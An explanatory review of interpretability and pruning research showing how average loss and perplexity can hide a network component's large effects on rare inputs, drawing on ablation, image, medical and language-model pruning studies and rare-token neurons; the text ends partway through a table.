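# Whether network components with little effect on average loss can still matter for rare behaviours

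## What average loss shows about a component, and what it can hide

Interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. A network is a long series of simple numerical operations, and training adjusts their settings, called weights, until the outputs come close to the desired ones. Because nobody sets the weights by hand, researchers often study a network by disabling one part, running the network again and measuring how much worse it performs. They leave a part out of the explanation if disabling it makes little difference, and engineers who want a smaller network may delete it permanently.

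A model's performance is usually measured by its prediction error averaged over a large dataset. This average may barely change even when the error on a few inputs changes a lot, so it can hide a component's effect on rare behaviours, such as reciting one memorised passage or responding to one unusual phrase.

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and at every position it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its error at that position is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6, and each extra nat means the probability was lower by a factor of about 2.7. Average loss is the mean over all tokens in the dataset. Many papers instead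 report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss, so a rise of 0.1 nats in average loss raises perplexity by about 10.5%.

A component is any part of a network that researchers can remove or alter separately, such as a single weight, a neuron, an attention head (a unit that carries information from one position in a text to another), a whole layer, or a direction in the space of the network's internal values. Researchers choose how finely to divide a network. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) divides one image classifier into 22,720 filters and another into 82,944 rows of weights. The language models examined in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have between 234 and 1,188 components when divided into attention heads and MLP blocks (the layers that process each position on its own), and between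 229,376 and 350,208 when divided into neurons.

### Ablation and its substitute values

Researchers ablate a component by removing its contribution to see what changes. The component's average effect is the resulting change in average loss. Its conditional effect is the change in loss, or in some other aspect of behaviour, on a chosen subset of inputs.

Later parts of the network still take the component's output as input, so every ablation has to replace that output with something. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a dataset, and resample ablation uses its output on another, randomly drawn input. Shah and colleagues caution that none of these methods truly removes the component, because the substitute pushes the network's internal values away from their normal range. Zeros can be especially disruptive. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific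 Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) cuts a model down to the components that one task needs, and has to keep more of them to preserve performance with zero ablation than with mean ablation. The paper attributes this to the fact that zeroing even an irrelevant component can disturb relevant ones in later layers, whereas the mean keeps the information common to all inputs.

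Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's value can do damage. Deletion removes the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, so the network treats the input as a different one or as something unlike anything in its training data. Their example is a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. If the information is removed, the sensible output is a probability of one half for each answer, which gives a loss of 0.69 nats. If the component's value is replaced with its value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong answer with full confidence and the loss is infinite.

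A measure of importance should capture deletion, and Li and Janson propose optimal ablation for this purpose. They replace the component's output with the single constant that raises the average loss least, which they search for by gradient descent. No other substitute chosen independently of the input can give a lower average loss, because a random substitute's loss is an average over constants and can't be lower than the loss from the best one. They compared ablation methods on the 156 attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. In each test sentence, one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. Loss here measures how far the predictions depart from the original model's.

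| Method | What replaces the component's output | Mean rise in loss per component |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | 0.0584 |
| Resample | Its output on another random input | 0.0559 |
| Mean | Its average output | 0.0405 |
| Optimal | The constant that does least damage | 0.0035 |

For the median component, the optimal score was 11.1% of the zero score. Li and Janson attribute all of the excess to spoofing, so on their account most of a typical component's zero score came from the zeros themselves. The choice of substitute does not always change the findings. Li and Subramani repeated their zero-ablation experiments with mean values and reached the same conclusions. But papers should still report the substitute, because a score is hard to interpret without it.

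Mean and optimal ablation can also hide a component's effect on rare inputs. Both replace the component's output with a constant derived from a dataset. Suppose a component outputs one fixed value on ordinary text and another on a rare kind of input. If the dataset contains only the rare kind, both constants will equal the value the component already outputs on those inputs, so ablation will change nothing. The effect appears only if the constant comes from ordinary text.

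### Frequency times effect

Sort the tokens of a dataset into kinds, so that each token belongs to exactly one. Let *p*₁ be the share of tokens of the first kind and *d*₁ the average change in loss on those tokens when the component is gone, and so on for the others. Then

average effect = *p*₁*d*₁ + *p*₂*d*₂ + *p*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a conditional effect, and each enters the average in proportion to its frequency.

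A component might matter on 1 token in 100,000 and have no effect on the rest. If ablating it raises the loss by 5 nats on the tokens where it matters, the probability of the correct token there is divided by about 148. A prediction that the model made with 90% confidence falls to 0.6%. Yet the average loss rises by only 0.00005 nats. It would rise by the same amount if ablating a component raised the loss by 0.00005 nats on every token, a change nobody would notice. The choice of ablation method can also change the score by much more than this. In Li and Janson's test, which covered one narrow task, switching from optimal to zero ablation changed the mean score by about a thousand times as much.

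Even detecting such an average takes a large sample. The standard error of a mean over *N* tokens is the standard deviation per token divided by the square root of *N*. In the example, the change in loss is 5 nats with probability 1 in 100,000 and otherwise zero, which gives a variance of 0.00025. For the mean of 0.00005 to be two standard errors above zero, *N* must be 4 × 0.00025 / 0.00005², or 400,000 tokens. A larger increase in loss at each occurrence would not reduce this number, because it would raise the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor. The required *N* is always about four divided by the frequency, which is enough text to contain about four occurrences. This calculation assumes that occurrences are independent, but unusual words and phrases tend to cluster in a few documents, and then the sample has to be larger still.

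For comparison, *Distributed Specialization* (2025), a study of neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia language models, used 25,088 tokens of web text for its ablations. A random sample of that size would have about a 78% chance of containing no token on which the component in the example matters. The study avoided this problem by focusing on rare tokens from the start.

Real ablations are noisier than the example so far, because a substitute value usually shifts the loss on many unrelated predictions, some up and some down. If these shifts average zero but have a standard deviation of 0.1 nats per token, the variance rises from 0.00025 to 0.01025, and the required sample grows to about 16 million tokens. If their average is not exactly zero, using more text won't remove the error. An average increase of 0.0005 nats per token would be ten times the size of the effect of interest, so the component's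 score would mostly reflect damage unrelated to its function. The effect is much easier to detect when the relevant tokens are already known, since a change of 5 nats is clear on a single token when the noise is 0.1.

### Four reasons for a small average effect

A component may have a small average effect because it does nothing. Every term in the sum is then zero, and an explanation that leaves the component out loses nothing. This is the only case in which a small average is a good reason to ignore the component, and we cannot tell this case from the other three by the average alone.

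The component may instead have a large effect on only a few inputs. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) demonstrates this with a one-layer model trained on artificial text. In this text, certain trigger tokens are followed by a copy of the token just before them, while after any other token the next one follows fixed probabilities. Zeroing the attention layer made loss on the copying task worse than random guessing but did not change loss on the rest of the text. Away from the triggers, the attention head put its attention on the marker at the start of the text and added almost nothing to the output, a state the paper calls dormant. If the triggers were rarer, the head's average effect would be smaller, even though it would do the same copying whenever a trigger appeared.

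Selective use of this kind seems to be common among fine-grained components. A neuron that matters for one addition problem will often not matter for another. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, Li and Subramani selected the 10% of a model's neurons with the highest estimated contribution. Neurons selected in at least half the examples made up only 3.9% of a given example's set, at the median across models and tasks. For attention heads and MLP blocks, the figure was 88.6%. The contributions were estimated with a gradient-based approximation. A second approximation selected rather different components but gave nearly the same figure for neurons, 4.5%.

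Increases and decreases in loss can also cancel. If ablation raises loss by half a nat on 2% of tokens and lowers it by half a nat on another 2%, the average effect is zero, even though the probability of the correct token has changed by a factor of 1.65 on 4% of tokens. Li and Janson point out that a model may give up some accuracy in one region of its inputs to improve accuracy in another, in which case an ablated model can outperform the original on a narrow task.

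Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, found that averaging is just as misleading when loss is tracked over training. Sudden improvements on different groups of examples happen at different times, so the average loss falls smoothly. They trained a model to add three-digit numbers and grouped individual predictions by how the loss on each fell. The groups matched the positions of the digits. Carrying a digit showed up as a separate skill only when the researchers also split each prediction's loss by the direction in which the weights were moving. The loss on a single example can itself be the sum of several effects, so effects can cancel out even when each example is examined separately.

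Finally, other components may make up for the missing one, in which case removing it alone understates what it contributes in the intact network.

### Missing inputs and free writing

The frequencies in the formula are specific to a dataset, so a kind of input missing from the dataset has a frequency of zero. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* reports that zeroing one head in Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, didn't change the loss on Wikipedia text but raised it on program code from GitHub. A study that used only Wikipedia would count this head as idle, and a larger sample of Wikipedia would only make that conclusion seem more certain. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) examines whether all the heads that look dormant can be removed at once without harming performance on a benchmark.

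Average loss also measures how well the model predicts text it didn't write. At each position, the model receives the correct preceding tokens, even if it would have predicted different ones. When it generates text, each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next, so one wrong token can spoil everything after it.

The same ablation can look more harmful when a model has to generate text than when only its probabilities are scored. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When they scored the probabilities that the models gave to the listed answers, only the earliest layers seemed to matter much. When the models had to write until they reached an answer, removing middle and deep layers also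 caused large drops. The questions were the same, so the difference comes from the method of measurement. These likelihood scores are accuracies, not average losses, but neither measure requires the model to continue from its own text.

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, report a similar gap after removing a quarter of a model's layers and briefly retraining the rest. One Llama model kept nearly 90% of its original score on multiple-choice tests but 63.4% on tasks that required written solutions, such as mathematics and code. The two groups of tests draw on different skills, and some of the gap arose because the written tasks needed skills, such as arithmetic, that pruning had damaged. Removing single layers near the middle of the Llama model lowered the probability of the first token of the right answer to sums like (7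 + 5) − 6, so the damage appears even when the model does not have to write out a solution.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can have a very low average loss on strings of zeros and ones that it copies wrongly. The proof covers transformers, the design behind current language models, provided that their method of encoding position meets a technical condition, as most common methods do. If such a model can copy some endless string with complete certainty, however much of it is supplied, then for every sufficient length there is another string that it copies wrongly, and its average loss on these strings tends to zero as they get longer. This happens because two long strings that differ in very few places produce almost the same internal state. For example, given a long row of zeros that ends in a one, the model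 writes only zeros. Only the last bit is wrong, so the longer the string, the less that error adds to the average loss. An error of 7 nats in a string of 1,000 bits adds 0.007 nats. The paper notes that this part of its argument depends mainly on the averaging and hardly at all on the form of the loss. It also reports the same trend, with a good deal of noise, in Gemma 3 4B, a language model from Google.

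### Other measures

Measuring loss on a subset of inputs directly shows a component's effect on those inputs, provided that someone can identify the subset in advance. That effect also needs to be compared with the effect on other subsets. When Li and Subramani ablated the attention heads and MLP blocks that one of their methods had selected for a task, accuracy on that task fell by only 0.7 percentage points more than when they ablated the sets selected for other tasks.

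Researchers can measure a component's largest effect on any single token, or a high quantile of its effects, without knowing in advance which tokens it matters for. But the quantile has to be high enough. The 99.9th percentile would miss a component that matters on 1 token in 100,000.

KL divergence measures how far the ablated model's whole distribution over next tokens departs from the original's. It is never negative, so improvements on some inputs cannot offset damage on others. Li and Janson add that it needs fewer samples, because a full distribution holds more information than the single token that came next. Averaging it over a dataset still dilutes rare effects, just as averaging loss does.

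The remaining option is to let the model write and count how often a behaviour occurs. Shrestha and colleagues counted unbalanced parentheses in generated code and found a sharp increase after removing layer 23 of a Qwen model. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) measured how much a model's earlier answers influence its next ones. Ablating one internal direction removed at least 86% of that influence in each of 19 models. In 14 of them, perplexity rose by no more than 9%, which is an increase in loss of less than 0.09 nats per token. In Gemma-2-27B, perplexity rose by a factor of 15.4, and the ablation damaged much more than this one behaviour.

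## Pruned networks that keep their accuracy and lose uncommon cases

Pruning is permanent ablation, usually of many components at once. Engineers set a share of a network's weights to zero to reduce its memory use and make it run faster, and some researchers do the same to disable triggers that an attacker has planted. The share of weights removed is the network's sparsity, so at 90% sparsity one weight in ten remains. Researchers usually judge a pruned network by its average accuracy or loss, and both often stay close to the original network's. Running both networks on the same inputs can directly reveal changes that those averages miss.

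### How pruning methods rank weights

Magnitude pruning removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. A weight *θ* stays if |*θ*| ≥ *τ*, where the threshold *τ* is set to give the desired sparsity. The ranking uses no data, although training chose the weights to lower an average loss. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, argue that the method often removes the wrong weights, because a small weight can be necessary for low error. Such a weight may receive a large input, for example, or later layers may amplify its output.

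SNIP, a more recent method, scores each weight by its estimated effect on the training loss *L*. Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, give the score as

|*θ* × ∂*L*/∂*θ*|

The derivative is the change in loss per unit change in the weight. Deleting the weight changes it by −*θ*, so multiplying the two gives a first-order estimate of the change in loss. Because *L* is an average over training examples, the derivative is also an average, and SNIP takes the absolute value only after averaging. A weight therefore scores zero if deleting it would raise the loss on some examples and lower it equally on others. SNIP computes its scores before training on the task. By the end of training, the average derivative should be near zero for every weight, so the scores would barely distinguish between weights.

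Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, published in 1990, estimate the damage from the curvature of the error, meaning how steeply it rises as a weight moves away from its trained value. If each weight *u*ᵢ changes by a small amount δ*u*ᵢ, the training error *E* changes by

δ*E* = Σᵢ *g*ᵢ δ*u*ᵢ + ½ Σᵢ *h*ᵢᵢ δ*u*ᵢ² + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ *h*ᵢⱼ δ*u*ᵢ δ*u*ⱼ + higher-order terms

Here *g*ᵢ is the slope of the error for one weight, *h*ᵢᵢ is its curvature, and *h*ᵢⱼ is the interaction between two weights. Le Cun and colleagues keep only the curvature term. They drop the slopes because training should end at a minimum, where the slopes are zero. They drop the interactions because the full matrix for a network of about 2,600 weights has some 6.5 million entries, and they assume that the higher-order terms are small. Deleting weight *k* changes it by −*u*ₖ, so its estimated cost, or saliency, is

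*s*ₖ = ½ *h*ₖₖ *u*ₖ²

By this measure a small weight can matter more than a large one if the error is much more sensitive to it.

Le Cun and colleagues tested the estimate on a network that recognized handwritten digits. Deleting weights in order of saliency raised the error much less than deleting them in order of size. The predicted rise matched the actual rise for about the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the weights. After that, the prediction was too low, partly because the estimate leaves out interactions between weights, including those that can make up for each other. With retraining, the network performed almost as well after 60% of its weights were deleted.

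The error and the curvature in these formulas are averages over the training set, so rare cases count for as little as they do in average loss. A curvature of 1,000 on one example in 10,000, and zero on the rest, gives the same average as a curvature of 0.1 on every example. Dropping the slopes can also hide damage, because they are zero only on average. Suppose deleting a weight raises the loss by 1 unit on a class that makes up 0.1% of the examples, purely through the slope for that class. At a minimum of the training loss the slopes must cancel, so the loss on the other examples falls by about 0.001 units on average, and the saliency includes neither change.

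### Images whose labels change

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, tested whether the small drop in accuracy after pruning is spread evenly or falls on a few kinds of image. Their main experiment used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They pruned by magnitude, gradually during training. Two networks trained the same way from different random starting weights will disagree on some images, so the researchers trained 30 networks for each setting and compared whole groups.

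For each class, they subtracted a network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on that class. They then compared the results for the 30 pruned networks and the 30 unpruned ones using Welch's t-test, which estimates how likely such a difference between two group means would be by chance. A class counted as significantly affected if the p-value was 0.05 or less. A class whose accuracy fell by exactly as much as overall accuracy would therefore not count.

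They also looked at individual images. An image is a Pruning Identified Exemplar, or PIE, if the pruned networks' most common label for it differs from the unpruned networks' most common label, regardless of which label is correct. For comparison, they tested quantization, which stores every weight with fewer bits but removes none.

| Compression | Accuracy (%) | Classes significantly affected | PIEs |
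|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68 | – | – |
| 30% pruned | 76.46 | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87 | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02 | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60 | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit floating point | 76.65 | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit, dynamic range | 76.10 | 144 | 2,193 |
| 8-bit, fixed point | 76.46 | 119 | 2,093 |

At 90% sparsity, overall accuracy fell by only about four points, but accuracy on 637 of the 1,000 classes shifted relative to the average, and the usual predicted label changed for one test image in ten. Among the affected classes, the average loss was far larger than the average gain.

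The counts at low sparsity are much weaker evidence than the counts of 372 and 637, which chance cannot account for. A threshold of 0.05 applied to 1,000 classes will flag about 50 of them even if pruning has changed nothing. The 68 classes flagged at 30% sparsity are not far above that, and the 58 flagged for 16-bit weights are closer still.

The PIE counts have a similar problem. At 30% sparsity, the fall in accuracy amounts to a net loss of 110 correct answers among 50,000 test images, but the usual label changed for 1,819 images. The unpruned networks were already only 26% accurate on these images, against 77% on the whole test set, so many of the changes must have been from one wrong label to another.

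People found many of the images ambiguous too. In a study with 85 volunteers, who did not know which images were PIEs, 20% of the PIEs had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of other images. Several objects appeared in 59% of PIEs and 40% of other images. Telling apart very similar classes, such as rock crab and fiddler crab, was necessary for 44% of PIEs and 9% of other images. If a photograph contains both a canoe and a paddle and the dataset accepts only one answer, a switch from "canoe" to "paddle" is weak evidence that the network has lost an ability.

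The result for 16-bit weights gives a rough idea of how much instability to expect. Rounding to 16 bits lowered accuracy by only 0.03 points but produced 2,019 PIEs, more than pruning 30% of the weights did. Hooker and colleagues describe training a separate group of networks for each compression method. If they did so here, most of these 2,019 images may have changed label only because the two groups started from different random weights. Comparing two groups of 30 unpruned networks would test this. If instability accounts for 2,019 PIEs at each sparsity level, it explains the whole count at 30% sparsity but leaves about 3,100 images unexplained at 90%. Some of those will also have switched from one wrong label to another.

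The result was similar on CelebA, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities. Pruning half the weights raised average accuracy slightly, from 94.73% to 94.81%, and produced 638 PIEs. The unpruned networks were right on about half of these, which is no better than guessing between two labels, so they had little ability on these images to lose.

The clearest evidence that pruned networks lose ability comes from a test scored against the correct labels. Hooker and colleagues measured accuracy on ImageNet photographs with artificial distortions added. Pruning to 90% sparsity reduced accuracy from 42.2% to 25.3% on images with impulse noise (scattered stray pixels), and from 69.5% to 64.1% on images with altered brightness. The second drop was not much larger than the drop on clean images. The ordinary test set did not include these distortions, so its average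 accuracy could not reveal their effect.

None of this yet shows that pruning harms rare cases most, because ImageNet's test set has the same number of images in every class. However, Hooker and colleagues report that images with infrequent attributes are over-represented among PIEs, and they suggest that an unpruned network uses most of its capacity on such images.

### Rare diseases in medical images

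Medical datasets allow a more direct test, since some conditions are hundreds of times more common than others. Khalid and colleagues used a set of chest X-rays in which "no finding" has 44,625 training images and the rarest condition, pneumomediastinum (air in the central part of the chest), has 88. Their second dataset covers eight kinds of skin lesion, with 203 to 10,944 training images each. They tested 960 configurations, one for every combination of the two datasets, two network architectures, four pruning methods, 20 sparsity levels from 0 to 95%, and three random seeds.

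They measured average precision, which summarises how well a classifier ranks images that show a condition above images that don't. For each condition, they found the lowest sparsity at which average precision had dropped by at least 20%, then correlated that sparsity with the logarithm of the condition's frequency. The correlation was positive for every pruning method, although its strength varied. It generally took more pruning to cause this drop for common conditions than for rare ones, with some exceptions. Rarer conditions also tended to lose more average precision at 95% sparsity.

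The overall score was the unweighted mean of average precision across conditions. The rarest disease therefore counted as much as the most common, but the mean still hid large differences. If average precision for one of 20 conditions fell from 0.4 to 0.2, the overall score would fall by only 0.01. Accuracy over all images would give a rare condition far less influence.

Measurement noise could account for part of the correlation. One chest condition has only 55 test images, so its score will fluctuate more as sparsity rises. A fluctuating score is likely to cross the 20% line earlier than a steady one, even if the underlying decline is the same. The correlation for skin lesions also rests on only eight points per setting. The larger losses for rare conditions at 95% sparsity are better evidence for an effect of frequency, because they do not depend on which score crosses a line first.

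The comparison between pruning methods has a more serious confound. Khalid and colleagues used SNIP and a related method, GraSP, to choose which weights to delete from a network trained only on ImageNet, then trained the remaining weights on the medical images. They applied magnitude and random pruning to networks that had already learned the medical task, and did not retrain them. SNIP preserved performance best overall, while magnitude pruning worked well up to a point and then failed abruptly. Khalid and colleagues acknowledge that SNIP's advantage could come from either its choice of weights or the training that followed. Testing magnitude pruning with the same training afterwards would separate the two explanations.

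"Forgetting" therefore refers to two processes in this study. Magnitude pruning makes a network lose something it had learned, whereas SNIP prunes the network before it learns the diseases, so a poor score on a rare disease shows that the smaller network failed to learn to recognise it. Khalid and colleagues suggest that rare diseases suffer in both cases because repeated exposure to a common disease gives the network many redundant ways to recognise it, while recognition of a rare disease depends on fewer. They did not test this directly.

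They also examined heat maps that highlight the parts of an image on which a prediction depends. With SNIP and GraSP pruning, masking the highlighted regions still lowered the model's confidence by about as much as before, even as predictive performance declined. So a plausible heat map from a pruned network is poor evidence that the network still recognises a disease reliably. Unlike predictive performance, heat-map quality was not consistently related to how common a disease was.

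### Hard tasks in language models

Studies of pruned language models have mostly sorted tasks by difficulty. Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) argue in *Junk DNA Hypothesis* that small weights hold knowledge needed for difficult tasks. The name refers to human DNA that does not encode proteins, which biologists dismissed as junk before some of it was found to have essential functions.

The experiments varied difficulty in six ways, including giving the model less training data for a task, fewer worked examples in the prompt, or a longer passage in which to find an answer. In each case, pruning did more damage as difficulty increased. With five worked examples in the prompt, the chat model Vicuna-7B kept its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, after losing up to 14% of its weights, but the same pruning lowered its score when the prompt had no examples. Damage from quantization did not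 increase as regularly with difficulty.

In one of the six comparisons, the scoring method produces part of the result. Yin and colleagues made multiple-choice questions harder by offering four options instead of two, and measured damage as a percentage of the original score. A model that starts at 60% and ends up guessing loses 17% of its score with two options and 58% with four, although it has lost all its knowledge in both cases. The trends for worked examples and passage length do not have this problem.

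Yin and colleagues also describe the damage as irreversible. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, and found that versions with their small weights intact did better than those without them, even when fine-tuning could regrow the missing weights. On several easier tasks, they could hold 90% of the weights fixed during fine-tuning without hurting performance. The trained values of the small weights therefore mattered more than the ability to adjust them. Fine-tuning is brief compared with the original training, so this does not rule out that longer retraining would help. But Shrestha and colleagues found that a model with some of its layers removed still made errors in simple arithmetic after training on nearly 100 billion more tokens.

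A task is hard for a model if the model often fails at it and rare if it seldom comes up, so a task can be one without the other. Reciting one memorised phone number, for example, is rare but may be easy. Finding a fact in a long document can be hard, even though it is a common request.

Pruning can also sharply reduce accuracy on hard tasks while barely changing average loss because errors compound over many steps. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right with a probability of 0.99. It solves 60.5% of such problems. If pruning lowers the probability to 0.98, the loss rises by about 0.01 nats per step, but the model solves only 36.4% of them. The damage is the same at every step, and no component needs to be specialised for rare inputs. A drop on a hard benchmark alone therefore doesn't show that pruning removed rarely used components.

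### Layers that seem unnecessary

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, tested whether such accumulated errors explain the effects of pruning. They removed a block of consecutive layers from models such as Llama-2-70B, choosing the block that rotated the model's internal values at the last token of a text by the smallest angle, averaged over many texts. A block that rotates these values a lot on a few texts and very little on the rest could have a small average angle. After removing the block, they briefly retrained the model on ordinary web text.

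Accuracy on MMLU stayed nearly flat until 45–55% of the Llama-2 models' layers had been removed, then dropped sharply to the level of guessing. The drop came at 35% for Mistral-7B and at 20% for the Qwen models. Average loss after retraining rose slowly and steadily from the first layers removed, with no jump where MMLU accuracy collapsed. While accuracy was nearly flat, average loss was therefore the more sensitive measure of damage.

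Any amount of pruning also made Llama-2-70B worse at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and at HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. Gromov and colleagues considered whether deep layers might be needed for reasoning, or whenever the model has to write many tokens before it answers. To test this, they had the model write out its reasoning on MMLU, and its accuracy again stayed fairly flat as they removed layers. Accuracy on HellaSwag, which requires no writing, fell as soon as they began removing layers. Both results favour the explanation based on reasoning.

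The evidence on writing is mixed, however. Song and colleagues tested newer and smaller models and found large drops on MMLU when the model had to generate text to reach an answer. The unpruned Llama-2-70B in Gromov and colleagues' experiment also scored only about 43% when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 69% when it answered directly, so it had less accuracy to lose.

### Facts that perplexity misses

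In *Compressing LLMs*, Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023) built the LLM-KICK benchmark to check claims, based mainly on perplexity, that pruning could remove half of a model's weights with almost no loss in performance. They pruned Vicuna models by magnitude and by two newer methods, SparseGPT and Wanda, and treated a pruned model as adequate if it kept at least 95% of the original's score on a task.

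Perplexity showed no significant change until sparsity reached 45–60%. On questions about specific facts, such as trivia about people and places, several methods met the standard at 20–25% sparsity, but none did at 30–35%. The pruned models still wrote fluently but got facts wrong. The limit for answering open-ended requests in conversation was about 25%, but summaries of news articles stayed good at much higher sparsity.

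Factual recall is the closest of these tasks to a rare behaviour. Any one fact determines very few tokens in ordinary text, whereas a trivia test consists almost entirely of such tokens. Another experiment supports this reading. When Jaiswal and colleagues supplied documents containing the answers, Vicuna-7B remained adequate up to about 40% sparsity and Vicuna-13B up to about 50%. Finding an answer in a supplied text is a general skill that many inputs require, and it survived pruning that had removed many stored facts. The benchmark does not sort facts by how often they appeared in training, so it cannot show whether the rarest were lost first.

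SparseGPT and Wanda also use a sample of text, called calibration data, to rank weights by importance. At 70% sparsity, SparseGPT preserved noticeably more MMLU accuracy with more samples, while Wanda's accuracy did not recover at any sample size. A kind of input missing from the calibration data can't directly influence the ranking.

*MuCRASP* (2026) reports an even wider gap between perplexity and performance in models that process both images and text. In its experiments, perplexity had little or no correlation with reasoning quality. After one method removed 25% of Gemma-3-4B, the model's reasoning score, as judged by another language model, fell from 67.71 to 5.35. Perplexity rose sharply only at a much higher level of pruning, long after the model had become useless. The drop in reasoning is too large to be confined to rare inputs, so their small share of the average cannot be the only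 reason perplexity failed to reflect it.

### Abilities that become harder to reach

A pruned model can fail a question even when it is still able to find the right answer. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) examines pruned reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Some reached the correct answer but then kept repeating themselves without committing to it. The study limited each response to 16,384 tokens and counted it as correct only if it committed to a correct final answer, so a model that solved a problem but didn't stop got the same score as one that couldn't solve it.

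*Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) gave original and pruned models the same number of attempts at each problem and recorded which problems each model solved at least once. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ. If pruning lowers *q* from 0.5 to 0.1, the model still has a 97% chance of solving the problem within 32 attempts.

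Some of the pruned models still solved the problems that the original had solved, despite their lower accuracy, and solved a few that the original had not. Severe pruning made their output less reliable. Pruning could also lower the success rate by quite different amounts on problems that the original model had solved about equally often, so a problem's difficulty before pruning does not fully determine how much its success rate falls.

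## Neurons that act mainly on rare tokens

Pruning changes many weights at once, so it seldom shows which part of a network a rare case depended on. Other researchers have ablated neurons one at a time to find those that matter mainly for infrequent tokens.

A few tokens, such as "the" and the comma, make up much of English text, while most of a model's vocabulary seldom appears. Token frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which a token's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the hundredth most common token appears about a hundredth as often as the most common one. If a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens followed this law exactly, its less common half would account for about 6% of a text. If a neuron lowered the loss by 0.1 nats on each of those tokens and had no other effect, ablating it would raise the average loss by only about 0.006 nats, because the average weights each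 effect by its frequency.

In *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024) measured how poorly average loss can reflect loss on rare tokens. They did not remove any component, but varied weight decay, a training setting that pulls a network's weights towards zero. They trained language models on film reviews and calculated both the ordinary average loss and a balanced loss, which averages the loss for each vocabulary entry separately and then averages across entries. A token seen five times therefore counts as much in the balanced loss as one seen 50,000 times. When they raised weight decay from 0 to 1, the ordinary loss rose from 0.051 to 0.068 nats, while the balanced loss rose from 0.066 to 0.163. These losses are for training text that the models had almost memorised, so the gap may be different on new text.

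### How the studies identify the neurons

Three 2025 papers with Jing Liu as first author look for neurons that strongly influence rare tokens. *Emergent Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) introduced the method, *Distributed Specialization* applied it to larger models, and *No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025) examined how the neurons are organised. All three study the final MLP layer, which is followed only by a normalisation step and the unembedding matrix. This matrix turns the network's internal values into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

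*Distributed Specialization* drew its 25,088 tokens from C4, a collection of web text. It took token frequencies from the Pile, the training data of the Pythia models, and from OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's unreleased training data. It discarded every token less frequent than the "elbow", the point where the frequency curve bends sharply, because results for those tokens were noisy and unstable. It classed the remaining tokens below the 15th percentile of frequency as rare and the others as common, and the overall pattern held at other percentiles. The findings therefore do not cover the very rarest tokens, which average loss reflects least.

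Next, the researchers apply mean ablation to each neuron. If *x* is the network's internal state after the final layer, *nᵢ* the activation of neuron *i*, *n̄ᵢ* its mean activation and *wᵢ* its output weights, the ablated state is

*x̃*⁽ⁱ⁾ = *x* + (*n̄ᵢ* − *nᵢ*) *wᵢ*

The neuron's influence is the average absolute change in loss over the chosen tokens:

Δloss(*i*) = mean of | *L*(*x*) − *L*(*x̃*⁽ⁱ⁾) |

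Finally, they rank the neurons by influence and plot influence against rank, with both on logarithmic scales.

The number of rare tokens behind these averages is uncertain. If 25,088 is the sample size before filtering and the percentile refers to the vocabulary, Zipf's law implies that only about 360 rare tokens would remain.

The meaning of "rare" also varies. Liu split tokens at the 50th percentile to get groups of similar size. Under Zipf's law, the rare group would make up about 6% of a text if the split halves the vocabulary, but would include every token beyond about the 170th most common if it halves the text. The paper's appendix instead defines rare tokens as those that appear fewer than 100 times in OpenWebText and common tokens as those that appear more than 10,000 times.

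### A plateau above a power law

All three papers report the same general pattern. A small group of neurons has an unusually large influence on rare tokens. Below them, influence declines with rank along a power law, which is a straight line on these scales:

log Δloss ≈ −*κ* log(rank) + *β*

The influence of the remaining neurons falls more steeply than the line. In Pythia-410M, Liu and colleagues placed 1.7% of the layer's neurons in the top group and 87.4% in the bottom group.

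| Study | Tokens counted as rare | Models | Size of the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Below the 50th percentile, correctly spelled English words only | Pythia and GPT-2, 70 million to 1.5 billion parameters | 1.7% of neurons in Pythia-410M |
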